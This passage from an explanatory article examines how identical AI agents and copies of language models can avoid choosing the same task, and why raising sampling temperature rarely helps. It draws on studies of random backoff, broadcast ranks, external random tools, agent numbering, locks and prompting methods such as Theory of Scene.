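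With two computers, the chance of choosing the same delay is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, so all three attempts fail only one time in 64. Doubling the range of delays is useful because the number of computers trying to transmit is unknown. A small range can be enough for two, but a large group will keep colliding until the range is wide enough. The computers start afresh with each new message, unlike the agents that settle on fixed tasks, so this method suits work that arrives irregularly, such as edits by coding agents that occasionally need the same file.

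### Drawing ranks

Agents that can communicate can avoid clashes entirely if each draws a random number and broadcasts it. Every agent then sees the same list of numbers and applies the same deterministic rule, for example that the agent with the highest number takes task A and the agent with the next highest takes task B. The only randomness is in the draws, which must be independent, because copies that computed their numbers in the same way from a shared seed would all tie.

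Itai and Rodeh's method for choosing a leader in a ring uses less information. When *a* processors remain, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. The candidates send a signal around the ring so that every processor can count them. A single candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they go on to the next round, and if there are none, the same *a* processors try again. Two processors need two rounds on average. As the ring grows, the average approaches only 2.44 rounds, although each round takes longer because the signal travels further.

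This method requires the processors to know how many of them there are. Without that knowledge, even randomness may not be enough to choose a single leader. *Leader Election* gives the example of a ring that might have three processors or six. In a ring of six, each processor might draw the same random bits as the one opposite it. The processors could not distinguish this from a ring of three, so they would choose two leaders.

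When agents draw and broadcast ranks, the remaining risk is a tie. Patil and colleagues calculate it for n agents that each broadcast k random bits, which gives 2ᵏ possible numbers. The chance that all the numbers differ is

(1 − 1/2ᵏ)(1 − 2/2ᵏ) … (1 − (n − 1)/2ᵏ)

This is the one-step ceiling with K replaced by 2ᵏ. Agents that can communicate don't have to spread out over the tasks directly. They can draw random numbers from as large a set as they like, then use the ranks of those numbers to assign tasks. Without communication, ten agents choosing among ten tasks all pick different ones at most 0.04 per cent of the time. If each broadcasts ten random bits, their numbers all differ about 96 per cent of the time, and with 32 bits a tie occurs in about one in 95 million rounds.

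Patil and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that this is exactly the probability with which n identical agents can split n tasks. Their proof counts every tie as a failure, but agents that tie can still toss private coins and separate some of the time. If two agents broadcast no bits, the formula gives a success rate of zero, yet they can reach one half by each tossing a fair coin. The formula is therefore best understood as the success rate of agents that use no randomness beyond the numbers they broadcast.

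### Learning to use ranks

Patil and colleagues built this procedure into a neural network called Diamond Attention. Attention is the part of a network that sets how much weight each piece of input receives. At every step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and shares it with the team. A mask then hides from each agent all the agents with lower numbers, so the agent with the highest number attends only to the tasks, while the agent with the lowest takes account of all the others. All the agents run the same network, but the mask gives each of them different input, so they can learn to act differently.

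The first test of the rank mask was the XOR game, the two-player anti-coordination game described earlier. Agents with the mask succeeded every time, whether they sampled their actions or took the most probable one. Agents trained with six standard methods that lack such a mechanism scored 0.5 when they sampled and 0.0 when they took the most probable action. The paper calls these baselines deterministic, but they reached 0.5 only by sampling, and agents choosing by fair coin flips would get the same score.

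With three players and three actions, the rank mask again succeeded every time, while the same baselines scored 0.22 with sampling, matching the ceiling of 2/9. One other method, the Multi-Agent Transformer, also scored 1.0 in both games. Its agents choose one at a time, each seeing the earlier choices, in a fixed order that someone has to set beforehand.

Patil and colleagues trained the policy on two agents with three available actions, then tested it with three agents. It never succeeded, whether or not the agents sampled, whereas sampling alone had a success rate of 0.22. The procedure works for any number of agents, but the network had learned only the part it needed for two. It had probably learned one action for the higher-ranked agent and one for the lower, with no separate action for a third.

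Learning also becomes harder as teams grow. When five agents each choose one of five actions at random, they all choose different actions less than 4 per cent of the time, so they rarely receive a reward to learn from. Training at that size did not converge, even with extra rewards to guide it.

Another experiment used SMACLite, a simplified version of a combat game based on StarCraft. The agents trained in battles with five units on each side and then, without further training, fought larger battles with eight. Agents with the rank mask won 49.7 per cent of the larger battles. Agents without it won none, and neither did agents that used dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, instead of the mask. Patil and colleagues conclude that the agents needed a random ordering and that noise alone was not enough.

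The XOR results support this more directly, because there the agents have nothing else to tell them apart. Agents with dropout instead of the mask scored 0.5 with sampling and 0.0 without it, the same as the baselines. Dropout makes an agent's behaviour vary but gives the other agents no information about it, whereas every agent can see the rank numbers and act on them. The combat result also reflects how well a policy carries over to a larger battle, which may depend on more than symmetry breaking. In the combat scenario they had trained on, agents with the mask won 83 per cent of battles, while agents using any of the other methods won every one.

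The mask may be unnecessary when the environment separates the agents. In a foraging task where food reappeared at random places, agents without the mask did about as well as agents with it. The agents stood in different positions and saw food at different distances, so even a shared policy could send them in different directions.

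## What happens when language model agents are made more random?

In experiments, raising the sampling temperature has often done little to stop copies of a language model from picking the same task. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and an agent's wording can vary a great deal while its decision stays the same.

### Why temperature is a crude control

Two copies of an agent that reason in writing may both pick task A for different reasons, one because it comes first on the list and the other because it looks simplest. A higher temperature might only produce a wider range of reasons for picking A.

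In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six recent models a game in which two players each choose between two actions. In one version, the payoffs gave the model no reason to favour either action. Google's Gemma 4 reasoned step by step at temperature 1, and in all 1,440 replies it chose whichever action the prompt listed first.

An agent that answers without reasoning can be just as rigid, because the scores of its possible answers may be far apart. If answer A scores 20 points higher than answer B, the odds in favour of A are still about 22,000 to 1 at temperature 2. In another test, Foster told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and a second letter otherwise. When the two probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4's immediate answer was the more probable letter in all 23,040 replies, at every temperature that Foster kept.

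A high enough temperature would overcome any gap, but it also makes unlikely tokens more common everywhere else in the reply. Foster kept a temperature only if at least 95 per cent of an initial batch of replies were valid. Ballestero and colleagues tested temperature on a different set of models and had to leave out some whose output became unintelligible at extreme settings.

Lowering the temperature can also change which decision an agent makes most often. Suppose an agent's reply opens with "Task" 40 per cent of the time, "Since" 30 per cent and "Both" 30 per cent. Replies that open with "Task" always choose task A, and the others always choose task B. At temperature 1, the agent therefore chooses B 60 per cent of the time. A greedy decoder always starts with "Task", the most probable first token, and so always chooses A. Hydari and Iqbal describe greedy decoding as a series of locally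 most likely choices, and these need not produce the most probable decision.

In this example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of A from 40 to 47 per cent, and the rate at which two copies agree falls slightly, from 52 to 50 per cent. Agreement approaches 100 per cent only as the temperature approaches zero. Lowering the temperature never reduces agreement between copies of an agent that answers with a single token, but it can if the agent reasons first.

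Some current models have no temperature setting. Foster could choose the temperature for three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, run on their makers' servers. Foster set their temperature to 1 where the interface allowed it and otherwise used the provider's default. These providers do not disclose all their sampling settings, so a developer may not know how random a model's output already is.

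### Sixteen models and 301 people

Ballestero and colleagues tested the effect of temperature within a larger comparison of models and people. In November 2025, they put 12 open questions, such as "name a city" or "name a colour", to 16 language models and 301 people. In one condition, any valid answer would do. In another, they promised a reward for giving the same answer as a partner, and in the third, for giving a different one. Each person took part in one condition, while each model answered every question 50 times in all three, at its default temperature and with no memory of its earlier answers, for 28,800 responses in all.

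| Average agreement rate | Any valid answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Both models and people adjusted in the right direction, but copies of a model that were trying to differ still clashed more than a quarter of the time. Two agents choosing uniformly at random from 100 cities would clash 1 per cent of the time.

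When the models had to give different answers from each other, 33 per cent of their letters were Q, 30 per cent of their months were September, and 27 per cent of their colours were teal. People in the same condition chose the letter A most often, but it made up only 7 per cent of their answers. An automated analysis of the models' written reasoning found that they most often aimed for an obscure answer. This may explain why they failed, because if identical agents each reason that nobody else will think of Q, they all choose Q.

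The gap between 27 and 4 per cent overstates how much better people are at randomising. Two people have different memories and tastes, so they can give different answers without any randomness. A fairer comparison is between two people and two different models, which clashed 9 per cent of the time.

The models also varied widely. When copies of the same model were supposed to give different answers, those of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time and those of DeepSeek-R1 did so 11 per cent of the time. The Gemma copies agreed about as often when they were supposed to match. Reasoning models were significantly better at differing than the others. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy had no significant effect on average, though it did help models that don't reason. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier.

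Ballestero and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten of the models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. At the lowest temperature, copies agreed more often in all three conditions, and each increase was statistically significant. At the highest, they agreed less often in all three, but none of the decreases was significant. Even at that temperature, copies that were trying to differ clashed more often than people did.

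These results support lowering the temperature when copies have to match. The evidence for raising it when they have to differ is much weaker, although a test with only ten models could have missed a modest benefit.

Ballestero and colleagues also tested whether the models were simply unable to generate enough different answers. They told each model to list 100 valid answers, or as many as exist, and then choose one uniformly at random. The models had little trouble producing the lists. Copies that followed this procedure agreed 12 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent when prompted only to differ.

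The improvement is large and required no change in temperature, but the choices were still far from uniform. Ten of the questions allow about 100 answers, the letter question allows 26, and the month question allows 12, so uniform draws from identical lists would agree about 2 per cent of the time on average.

### When temperature makes little difference to a group

Temperature has mattered even less in longer games. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) had groups of 2 to 17 agents each submit a number, with the goal of making the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learned whether the total was too high or too low and, in half the games, by how much. The agents could not communicate and had 15 rounds.

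In groups of two and three, performance was broadly similar at all temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. Giving each agent a different temperature didn't help either. When DeepSeek-V3 agents were told the size of the error, for example, they needed 8.7 rounds on average with mixed temperatures and 8.5 with a single one, compared with 4.3 for people.

The structure of the game may explain this. Suppose two agents learn that their total is 34 too low. If each adds 34, the total becomes 34 too high, and if each then subtracts 34, it is 34 too low again. They can hit the target if each makes half the correction, or if one makes all of it and the other doesn't change its number. A little randomness in the numbers doesn't solve this, because adding 33 and 35 overshoots by as much as adding 34 twice.

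The models tended to overshoot. Maini and colleagues found that groups of models changed their total by about 1.4 for each unit of error, compared with about 0.8 for groups of people. Some people, but no models, kept the same number for an entire game. This was more common in larger groups, reaching 19 per cent of players in the largest. Agents running the same model often submitted nearly identical numbers, even though the researchers gave each agent its own seed wherever the model allowed it.

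Maini and colleagues then trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its number more often, and it went from almost never doing so to almost always doing so. Versions from partway through training often solved the most games. The group overshoots if every agent changes its number, and the total stays the same if none does. A moderate chance of keeping the same number is useful randomness here, but raising the temperature did not produce it.

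*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested the effect of temperature in a game about sharing a resource. Four agents take money from a pool that starts at $120. What remains doubles each round, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. In one version, all four agents have equal powers and can take at most $30 each. In another, one agent is a "king" who moves last and can take everything that remains.

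Borah ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, with five runs at each setting. With equal powers, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in every run. With a king, GPT-4o-mini's pool never survived, because at every temperature its king took around 90 per cent of what was left. GPT-4o's pool survived every run at the two lower temperatures and four out of five at each of the two higher ones.

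In the equal version, the agents do not need to break symmetry, because the group can safely take $60 a round and four identical agents can each take $15 throughout the game. Randomness does not help them, but a small amount does no harm because the pool recovers.

The two collapses with GPT-4o may be chance. If temperature had no effect, both would still occur in the ten higher-temperature runs about a quarter of the time. But higher temperature could plausibly have caused them. In the runs that reached the end, GPT-4o's king usually took about $15 a round and about $75 in the last. If the other agents have taken $36 between them, taking $75 leaves only $9. A king that does this a few rounds early ends the game for everyone, and even a small chance of it in each round adds up over 12 rounds.

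### Escaping a loop

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer view of what sampling can do, because its task does require symmetry breaking. Agents are placed on rings of 3, 5 or 11, and at each step every agent picks one of two colours, trying to avoid the colours of its two neighbours. Because the number of agents is odd, the best possible result is one clashing pair of neighbours. If all the agents start with the same colour and always switch after a clash, they switch together and clash again at every step.

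The researchers compared language models with simple random rules over 15 steps. A score of 100 per cent means the agents had only one clash throughout, and 0 means they did no better than their starting position.

| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (a reasoning model) | 72.5% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Rule that updates with probability 0.3 | 75.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
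| Purely random rule | 68.8% | 54.4% | 50.0% |

GPT-4.1 Nano scored close to zero although its temperature was 1. The larger GPT-4.1 and the smaller reasoning model o3-mini also failed to escape the loop. A model that samples every token can still choose its colour almost deterministically. On a ring of three, the agents escape only if some of them switch while the others stay. This happens in 63 per cent of steps if each agent switches with probability 0.3, but in only 3 per cent if each switches with probability 0.99.

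The o3 agents did much better. Each agent could write itself notes between steps. The o3 agents' notes started with a rule to avoid the neighbours' colours, and after repeated clashes some agents added a rule to wait a turn before switching. In one game on the ring of five, three agents kept their colours while the other two switched, and the group had a single clash one step later.

Waiting works only if some agents act while others wait. Sampling can help by giving the agents different notes, which lead them to act differently. But sampling may not be the only cause of these differences, because each agent's prompt also included its own number and its neighbours' numbers. In a small additional test, GPT-5.1 explicitly used these numbers to decide which agent should switch.

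The simple rule with probability 0.3 still came closer to the optimum than o3 on every ring, but o3 was steadier and almost never made a move that increased the number of clashes. When Parsaee and colleagues copied the final notes from a successful o3 game into the prompts of o3-mini agents, these agents escaped the loop on the ring of three in two out of three trials. The test was very small, but it suggests that a weaker model can follow a coordination rule it did not find by itself.

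### Can a model follow stated odds?

A developer could also use the prompt to tell each agent to switch with probability 0.3, but language models have a poor record with instructions like this. Foster lists several studies, including Van Koevering and Kleinberg's 2024 work on coin flips, in which models that had to sample from a stated distribution returned its most probable value.

Models have had similar trouble with rock-paper-scissors, where the best protection against a skilled opponent is to play each move a third of the time. According to Foster, Silva found in 2025 that models could state this strategy but failed to play it. Ballestero and colleagues cite another 2025 study of the game, by Guo and colleagues, as evidence that options near the start of a list stand out more to models.

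Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate calls for each probability. When the prompt asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" 45 per cent of the time, it did so in only 2 per cent of calls. All eight models almost always answered "0" when the stated probability was below one half and "1" when it was above. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the highest setting available, had essentially no effect.

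The models behaved as if the more probable option were the correct answer. Yang and Zhang suggest that this behaviour comes from training on problems with a single right answer, though they did not test this explanation. The effect could override a model's preference for certain words. Gemini strongly favoured "sun" over "moon" when the odds were equal, but never chose "sun" when its stated probability fell to 49 per cent.

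This behaviour would defeat a randomised policy for dividing work. If a prompt told the ten robots from the earlier example to choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, they would all choose c.

Foster's experiment, published in November 2026, covered nine probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent and shows that newer models still have the problem. Reasoning made the choices more deterministic. When the odds were unequal, Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more probable option after reasoning, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies.

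At equal odds, an overall share near one half can hide the effect of the order in which the prompt lists the two options. Foster varied this order and measured how often Gemini chose the letter named first in the instruction about the odds. Gemini chose it 35 per cent of the time when it came first in the list and 67 per cent when it came second, or 51 per cent overall. Identical agents all see the same order, so a developer who wants to know how often copies will clash has to measure their agreement under one fixed prompt.

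Showing a model its own record did not fix this. In sequences of ten choices at equal odds, five of the six models moved to between 49 and 55 per cent, but mostly by alternating. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, whereas independent fair coin flips would produce about 12 such sequences. Alternating does not break symmetry, because two copies that start on the same task switch together and clash in every round.

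### Supplying the randomness from outside

The most effective remedy in Foster's experiment was a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. To choose A with probability 0.3, for example, an agent can call the tool and choose A if the number is below 0.3. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between an option's stated probability and how often each model chose it.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Expected from perfect randomising |
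|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

With the tool, all six models came close to the error that even a perfect randomiser would show in a limited number of trials. Without it, they did no better than a model that always takes the more probable option and splits its choices evenly only at equal odds. Such a model would be off by 15.4 points.

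Models do not always use the tool when it is available. Foster also offered it in asymmetric matching pennies, a variant of the coin game described earlier, in which an opponent can exploit a predictable player. The prompt described the payoffs but did not tell the model to randomise. Haiku used the tool in nearly every decision. Gemma 4 used it in 98 per cent of decisions when the payoffs were balanced, but in only 7 per cent when one prize was larger.

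The models showed a similar gap between reasoning and action without the tool. In the sample of replies Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always worked out the correct odds and then argued for a single action. In one reply, the model wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". Foster concludes that when the right odds are known, stating them and supplying the tool is better than leaving the whole decision to the model. The game was competitive, so the rates of tool use may differ for agents that share a goal.

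Explicit instructions also helped in another competitive game. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tested five models in a game where the best strategy is to choose uniformly at random. Foster notes that the system supplied the random choices, so a model only had to decide whether to use them. Weaker models stayed deterministic whatever the prompt. Stronger ones randomised more, especially when told that uniform play was the equilibrium, but they stopped doing so against weak opponents.

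A developer can avoid the problem of unused tools by drawing the random number in advance and putting it in the prompt. One copy's prompt might contain 0.31 and the other's 0.70, along with the rule "below 0.5, take task A; otherwise take task B". The model then only has to apply the rule. Foster's results with the tool suggest that current models can do this reliably, although Foster did not test numbers placed in the prompt. The log also records each number, which makes a failed run easier to study.

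The software must draw a separate random number for each copy, or the rule will lead them all to the same task. If the agents are choosing between two known tasks, the software could just as well pick each agent's task at random and name it in the prompt. A random number is more useful when the agents discover their options as they work, for instance when two coding agents find several failing tests and each must pick one to repair.

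Models can also produce the random input themselves. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), Misaki and Akiba proposed a method in which the model first writes a random string and then uses a fixed rule to turn it into a choice. They report that capable models came close to the stated probabilities, and that the randomness improved as the models reasoned for longer. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) used the method as a baseline and allowed up to 2,048 tokens per answer so that the string and the reasoning would fit.

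This method makes better use of temperature. If two copies each write a string of 20 tokens, with a 70 per cent chance of writing the same token at each position, their strings will be identical less than once in a thousand attempts. A suitable rule, such as adding up the characters' positions in the alphabet and checking whether the total is odd or even, can turn these differences into a nearly fair coin flip. Under greedy decoding, however, both copies would write the same string and make the same choice. The method is also slower than a tool call, and the model has to do the arithmetic correctly.

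Giving each copy a different prompt may lead the copies to choose differently without random numbers, but only if the prompts differ in a way that is relevant to the choice. Ballestero and colleagues told 14 of their models that they were playing on behalf of particular people, and described each person's age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education. These descriptions made the models behave more like people, but when the task was to choose differently, copies still made the same choice far more often than people did. Across all pairs of models, the descriptions did not make the models any better at choosing differently, and made them worse at choosing the same option. An agent told that it represents a 45-year-old nurse has little reason to choose one colour over another.

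Giving the two copies different procedures worked better. When one copy listed 100 answers and picked one at random, while the other received only the ordinary instruction to differ, they agreed 4 per cent of the time, about as often as two people do. When both copies used the list, they agreed 12 per cent of the time. Ballestero and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the copies no longer following the same instructions.

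## Can roles, identifiers or turn-taking replace randomness?

A developer who can put a different random number in each copy's prompt can just as easily put in a serial number, along with the rule "take the task whose place in the list matches your number". The copies still run the same deterministic policy, but they now receive different observations, so copy 1 always takes task A and copy 2 always takes task B.

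The number has nothing to do with the payoffs. Game theorists call such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry. The standard example is a territorial dispute between two evenly matched animals, where the one that was there first can fight and the newcomer can give way. Either this rule or its reverse settles the dispute, as long as both animals know which of them is the owner and follow the same rule.

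### Numbers, turns and locks

A numbering rule works only if each agent has a different number and knows its own, and all the agents list the tasks in the same order. If there are more tasks than agents, each agent also needs to know how many agents there are. Agent 2 of 5 can then take tasks 2, 7, 12 and so on.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of up to five agents 20 small programming tasks. In one version, a program assigned the tasks in advance, and in the other, the agents claimed tasks themselves. Teams with assigned tasks worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent (the median over all runs). Teams that claimed their own tasks worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, and their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks.

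Each agent that claimed its own tasks had a name, but no rule linked names to tasks. In one run, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 all claimed task 1 in the first round and then wrote different versions of it. One rounded numbers to three decimal places and another to two.

Fixed assignments work less well when some agents are slow. The slowest agent in a round typically finished 2.6 seconds behind the average with assigned tasks, but 1.4 seconds behind when agents could pick up any remaining task. Assigned tasks may also overlap. In the system that *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes, a manager agent gives each engineer agent its own set of files, but conflicts still occur because an engineer may need to edit a shared file outside that set.

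If agents take turns choosing and each sees the earlier choices, the rule "take the first free task" is enough to stop two agents from choosing the same one. Someone has to set the order, and later agents have to wait. If each choice takes a minute, the last of ten agents waits nine minutes to choose, although the agents can still work in parallel.

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested several of these arrangements on the dining philosophers problem, using five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20 or 30 runs of each.

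| Arrangement | Runs ending in deadlock | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, all act at once | 90% | 0.15 |
| Even numbers start with the right fork, odd numbers with the left | 0% | 0.73 |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two sometimes before grabbing | 0% | 0.28 |
| Default prompt, philosophers act in turn | 0% | 0.06 |

Every prompt, including the default, gave the philosopher a name, so names alone did not prevent deadlock. The rule based on odd and even numbers produced by far the most meals, but it was the least fair of the arrangements without deadlock because the same philosophers had the advantage in every run. A developer could share the advantage more equally over many runs by rotating the numbers.

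Acting in turn produced few meals partly because only one philosopher acted in each time step. It also did not work for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60 per cent of runs and Grok 4.1 in 25 per cent, mostly because the philosophers chose to wait so often that they ran out of time.

**Locks.** A lock lets one agent claim a task and blocks the others from claiming it. No one has to number the agents, because the first claim to arrive gets the task and it doesn't matter which agent made it. A lock needs a single place that handles claims one at a time, and a way to free a task if the agent holding it crashes.

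Locks prevent two agents from holding the same task, but both can still try to claim it. If 16 deterministic agents all try to claim the first free task, 15 fail on the first attempt, 14 on the second, and so on, for a total of 120 refused claims. Choosing a free task at random would spread out the claims and reduce refusals.

Locks also depend on the agents using them properly. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for writing software, found that locks slowed twenty agents to the throughput of two or three, and the agents spent most of their time waiting. Some agents crashed while holding a lock, and others changed the shared coordination file without taking one. In another account of the same approach, Cursor says that agents held locks for too long or failed to release them. The company later divided its agents into planners and workers.

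### Who hands out the numbers?

The program that starts the agents can usually number them as it does so. A shared counter can also give each agent the next number on request. In both cases, something outside the agents handles them one at a time.

Identical agents cannot work out their own numbers, so unless someone assigns the numbers, the agents have to draw them at random and compare them, as in the procedure for drawing ranks.

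Agents that already differ in some way may also be able to agree on an order by talking. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiment, the philosophers had different names and the model ran at its default temperature. One round of messages before each action left the deadlock rate at 87 per cent. With three rounds, none of the 20 runs ended in deadlock.

### A label without a rule

Yuan and colleagues used their DivvyBench environment to test whether a label is enough for agents to coordinate when they cannot talk. Two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, which are coloured balls, areas of a survey grid or places in a home. When the agents have to divide the targets, one agent alone would need only eight steps, so a pair that runs out of time has done worse than a single agent could.

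One agent was labelled Leader and the other Follower, and the prompt stated that the labels were the only difference between them. In the version with balls, pairs at temperature zero never completed an episode that required them to divide the targets, whether or not the agents had labels.

The labels give the agents different observations, but this helps only if it changes what they do, and the label "Leader" does not specify which balls the leader should take. Both agents reached for the same prominent ball, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

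A higher temperature made the agents choose different targets on some steps, but they still collided too often to divide the targets reliably. When both agents had to take the same ball, the added randomness hurt performance because they sometimes reached for different ones.

In their main experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared their method, Theory of Scene, with six others over 150 episodes of each kind. The agents ran Qwen3.5-35B at temperature 0.7. All the agents had labels, and the methods differed only in how the prompt told the agents to reason.

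| How the agents reason | Divide all targets | Take all targets together | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning (ReAct) | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Pick the option that stands out (Focal) | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| Reject arbitrary conventions (CFD) | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| Predict the partner's action (Classic ToM) | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Infer the partner's intention (ProAgent) | 68.7% | 72.0% | 34.7% |
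| Test hypotheses about the partner (HypMinds) | 66.0% | 62.0% | 47.3% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

The comparison leaves out uniform random choice, which by the earlier calculation clears eight targets within ten steps about 98 per cent of the time. The low scores in the first column therefore show that these models' sampling was far from uniform, not that chance is a poor way to divide work. Theory of Scene wasted about 15 per cent of its steps, compared with about 30 per cent for uniform choice, and it also works when the agents have to take targets together, where uniform choice would nearly always fail.

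### Why predicting a copy fails

Three of the methods ask each agent to predict what its partner will do and then respond. Suppose the agents have to divide the targets. Agent 1 expects its partner to take the red ball, so it takes the blue one. If the partner is an exact copy, it makes the same prediction and also takes the blue ball, so the agents collide and both predictions are wrong.

Each agent avoids the ball it expects its partner to take. If the partner is an exact copy, it avoids the same ball, so the prediction is wrong whichever ball they predict.

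The agents in the experiment had different labels and sampled their replies, so they were not exact copies, but their predictions were still poor. Agents using Classic ToM predicted their partner's target correctly 34 per cent of the time on the first step and 31 per cent on later steps, when they could see their partner's past choices. When both had to take the same target, their predictions were correct about 92 per cent of the time, but plain reasoning already worked well in that task.

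When the agents predicted what their partner would do, their success rate at dividing targets still rose from 41 to 73 per cent. A wrong prediction does no harm if the agents choose different targets, which can happen because sampling sometimes gives them different predictions. This variation also makes it harder for them to meet at one target, which may be why their success rate at taking targets together fell from 97 to 87 per cent.

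### Deriving a division from the scene

Theory of Scene is a set of instructions added to the prompt, with no extra training. The agent works through them in order at every step:

1. It describes the current situation.
2. It decides whether the roles already divide the work, as they might for a cook and a waiter, or whether all the agents are working on the same targets.
3. It decides what each target requires: all the agents at once, exactly one agent, or several stages in sequence.
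4. It puts the targets in an order that every agent can work out. If a target needs everyone, all the agents take the first one on the list. If targets need one agent each, every agent takes its own share according to its role. If there are stages, each agent works on the stage that belongs to its role.
5. It chooses a permitted action that fits this plan.

In one mixed episode, the red, blue, green and yellow balls needed both agents, while the orange, purple, pink and brown balls needed exactly one. Both agents planned to start with red, the first of the two-agent balls. By the fifth step, they had cleared all four two-agent balls, and the Leader took orange.

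Yuan and colleagues then kept these instructions and varied the labels and temperature. The table shows how often the agents divided all the targets.

| Labels | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Leader and Follower | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Without labels, the instructions sent both agents to the same target, and raising the temperature barely helped. With the labels A0 and A1, a little randomness helped, perhaps because it let agents that had divided the targets differently stop clashing repeatedly. With Leader and Follower, randomness only increased the share of wasted steps, from 9 per cent at temperature zero to 15 per cent at the higher settings. When the agents had to take every target together, they succeeded in every episode, whatever the labels and temperature.

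The 0.7 per cent in the first row is a single episode out of 150. Uncontrolled variation probably separated the agents in that one.

Much of Theory of Scene's success came from the rule in its prompt for turning an agent's label into a share of the work. The other methods also gave agents labels, but did not include this rule. When Yuan and colleagues added it to Classic ToM, success at dividing targets rose from 73 to 89 per cent, but success at taking them together fell from 87 to 69 per cent. The Classic ToM agents still based their actions on predictions, which could differ even when the agents agreed about the scene.

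The rule also depends on the agents using the same order. In another test, the two agents saw the targets listed in different orders. When they had to divide the targets, plain reasoning still succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes, because each agent tended to take the first item on its own list, but it succeeded in less than 1 per cent when they had to take targets together. Theory of Scene succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes when dividing targets and 92 per cent when taking them together. In the version with balls, agents using Theory of Scene often sorted the colours alphabetically, which gave them the same order regardless of how the targets were listed.

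Agents that follow the same rule can also all make the same mistake. In a game called GovSim, five agents draw on a shared pool of resources that regrows each round. Agents using Theory of Scene usually divided the sustainable part of the pool equally. In some runs, however, they divided the whole pool in one round, and it collapsed at once.

### Thirteen models facing copies of themselves

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can break symmetry in a single round without being given a rule. They told each of 13 models that the other player was a copy of the same model. The two copies could not communicate, and the games offered between two and ten actions.

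The scores run from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a stable outcome in which both players use the same policy. In the two-action anti-coordination game described earlier, agents that toss fair coins score 0, agents that always choose different actions score 1, and agents that always choose the same action score −1.

Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types, including anti-coordination. Several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, did well in games that reward matching but scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination. In the two-action game, a score of −0.5 means the agents clash three times out of four.

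GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.86 in the two-action game, which means its two copies chose different actions 93 per cent of the time. Two agents that draw independently from the same distribution can do so at most half the time, so the copies must have received some difference they could use. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the poor results to the players having no external signal or player number to break the tie, but that cannot be right for Luna.

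The most likely candidate is the player number. The paper describes the two copies as being queried "as Players 1 and 2", but it does not include the prompts, so the models may not have seen these labels. The same test also included battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to choose the same action but each prefers a different one. A player has to know which payoffs are its own in this game, which suggests that the models at least knew which side they were on.

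Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in that game. With the payoffs in the paper's two-action example, this would mean the copies matched about 6 per cent of the time. Two agents drawing from the same distribution over two actions would match at least half the time. The copies were evidently responding to different information, and each may have chosen the action it preferred.

If the models saw their player numbers in the anti-coordination game, GPT-5.6 Luna probably used a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 the second", while the weaker models had the same labels but didn't find a rule. This explanation fits the DivvyBench results but is an inference. It is also unclear whether the strongest models could do the same in larger groups, because Sinishaw and colleagues left them out of the games with four to six agents to save money.

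### Sixteen agents building a compiler

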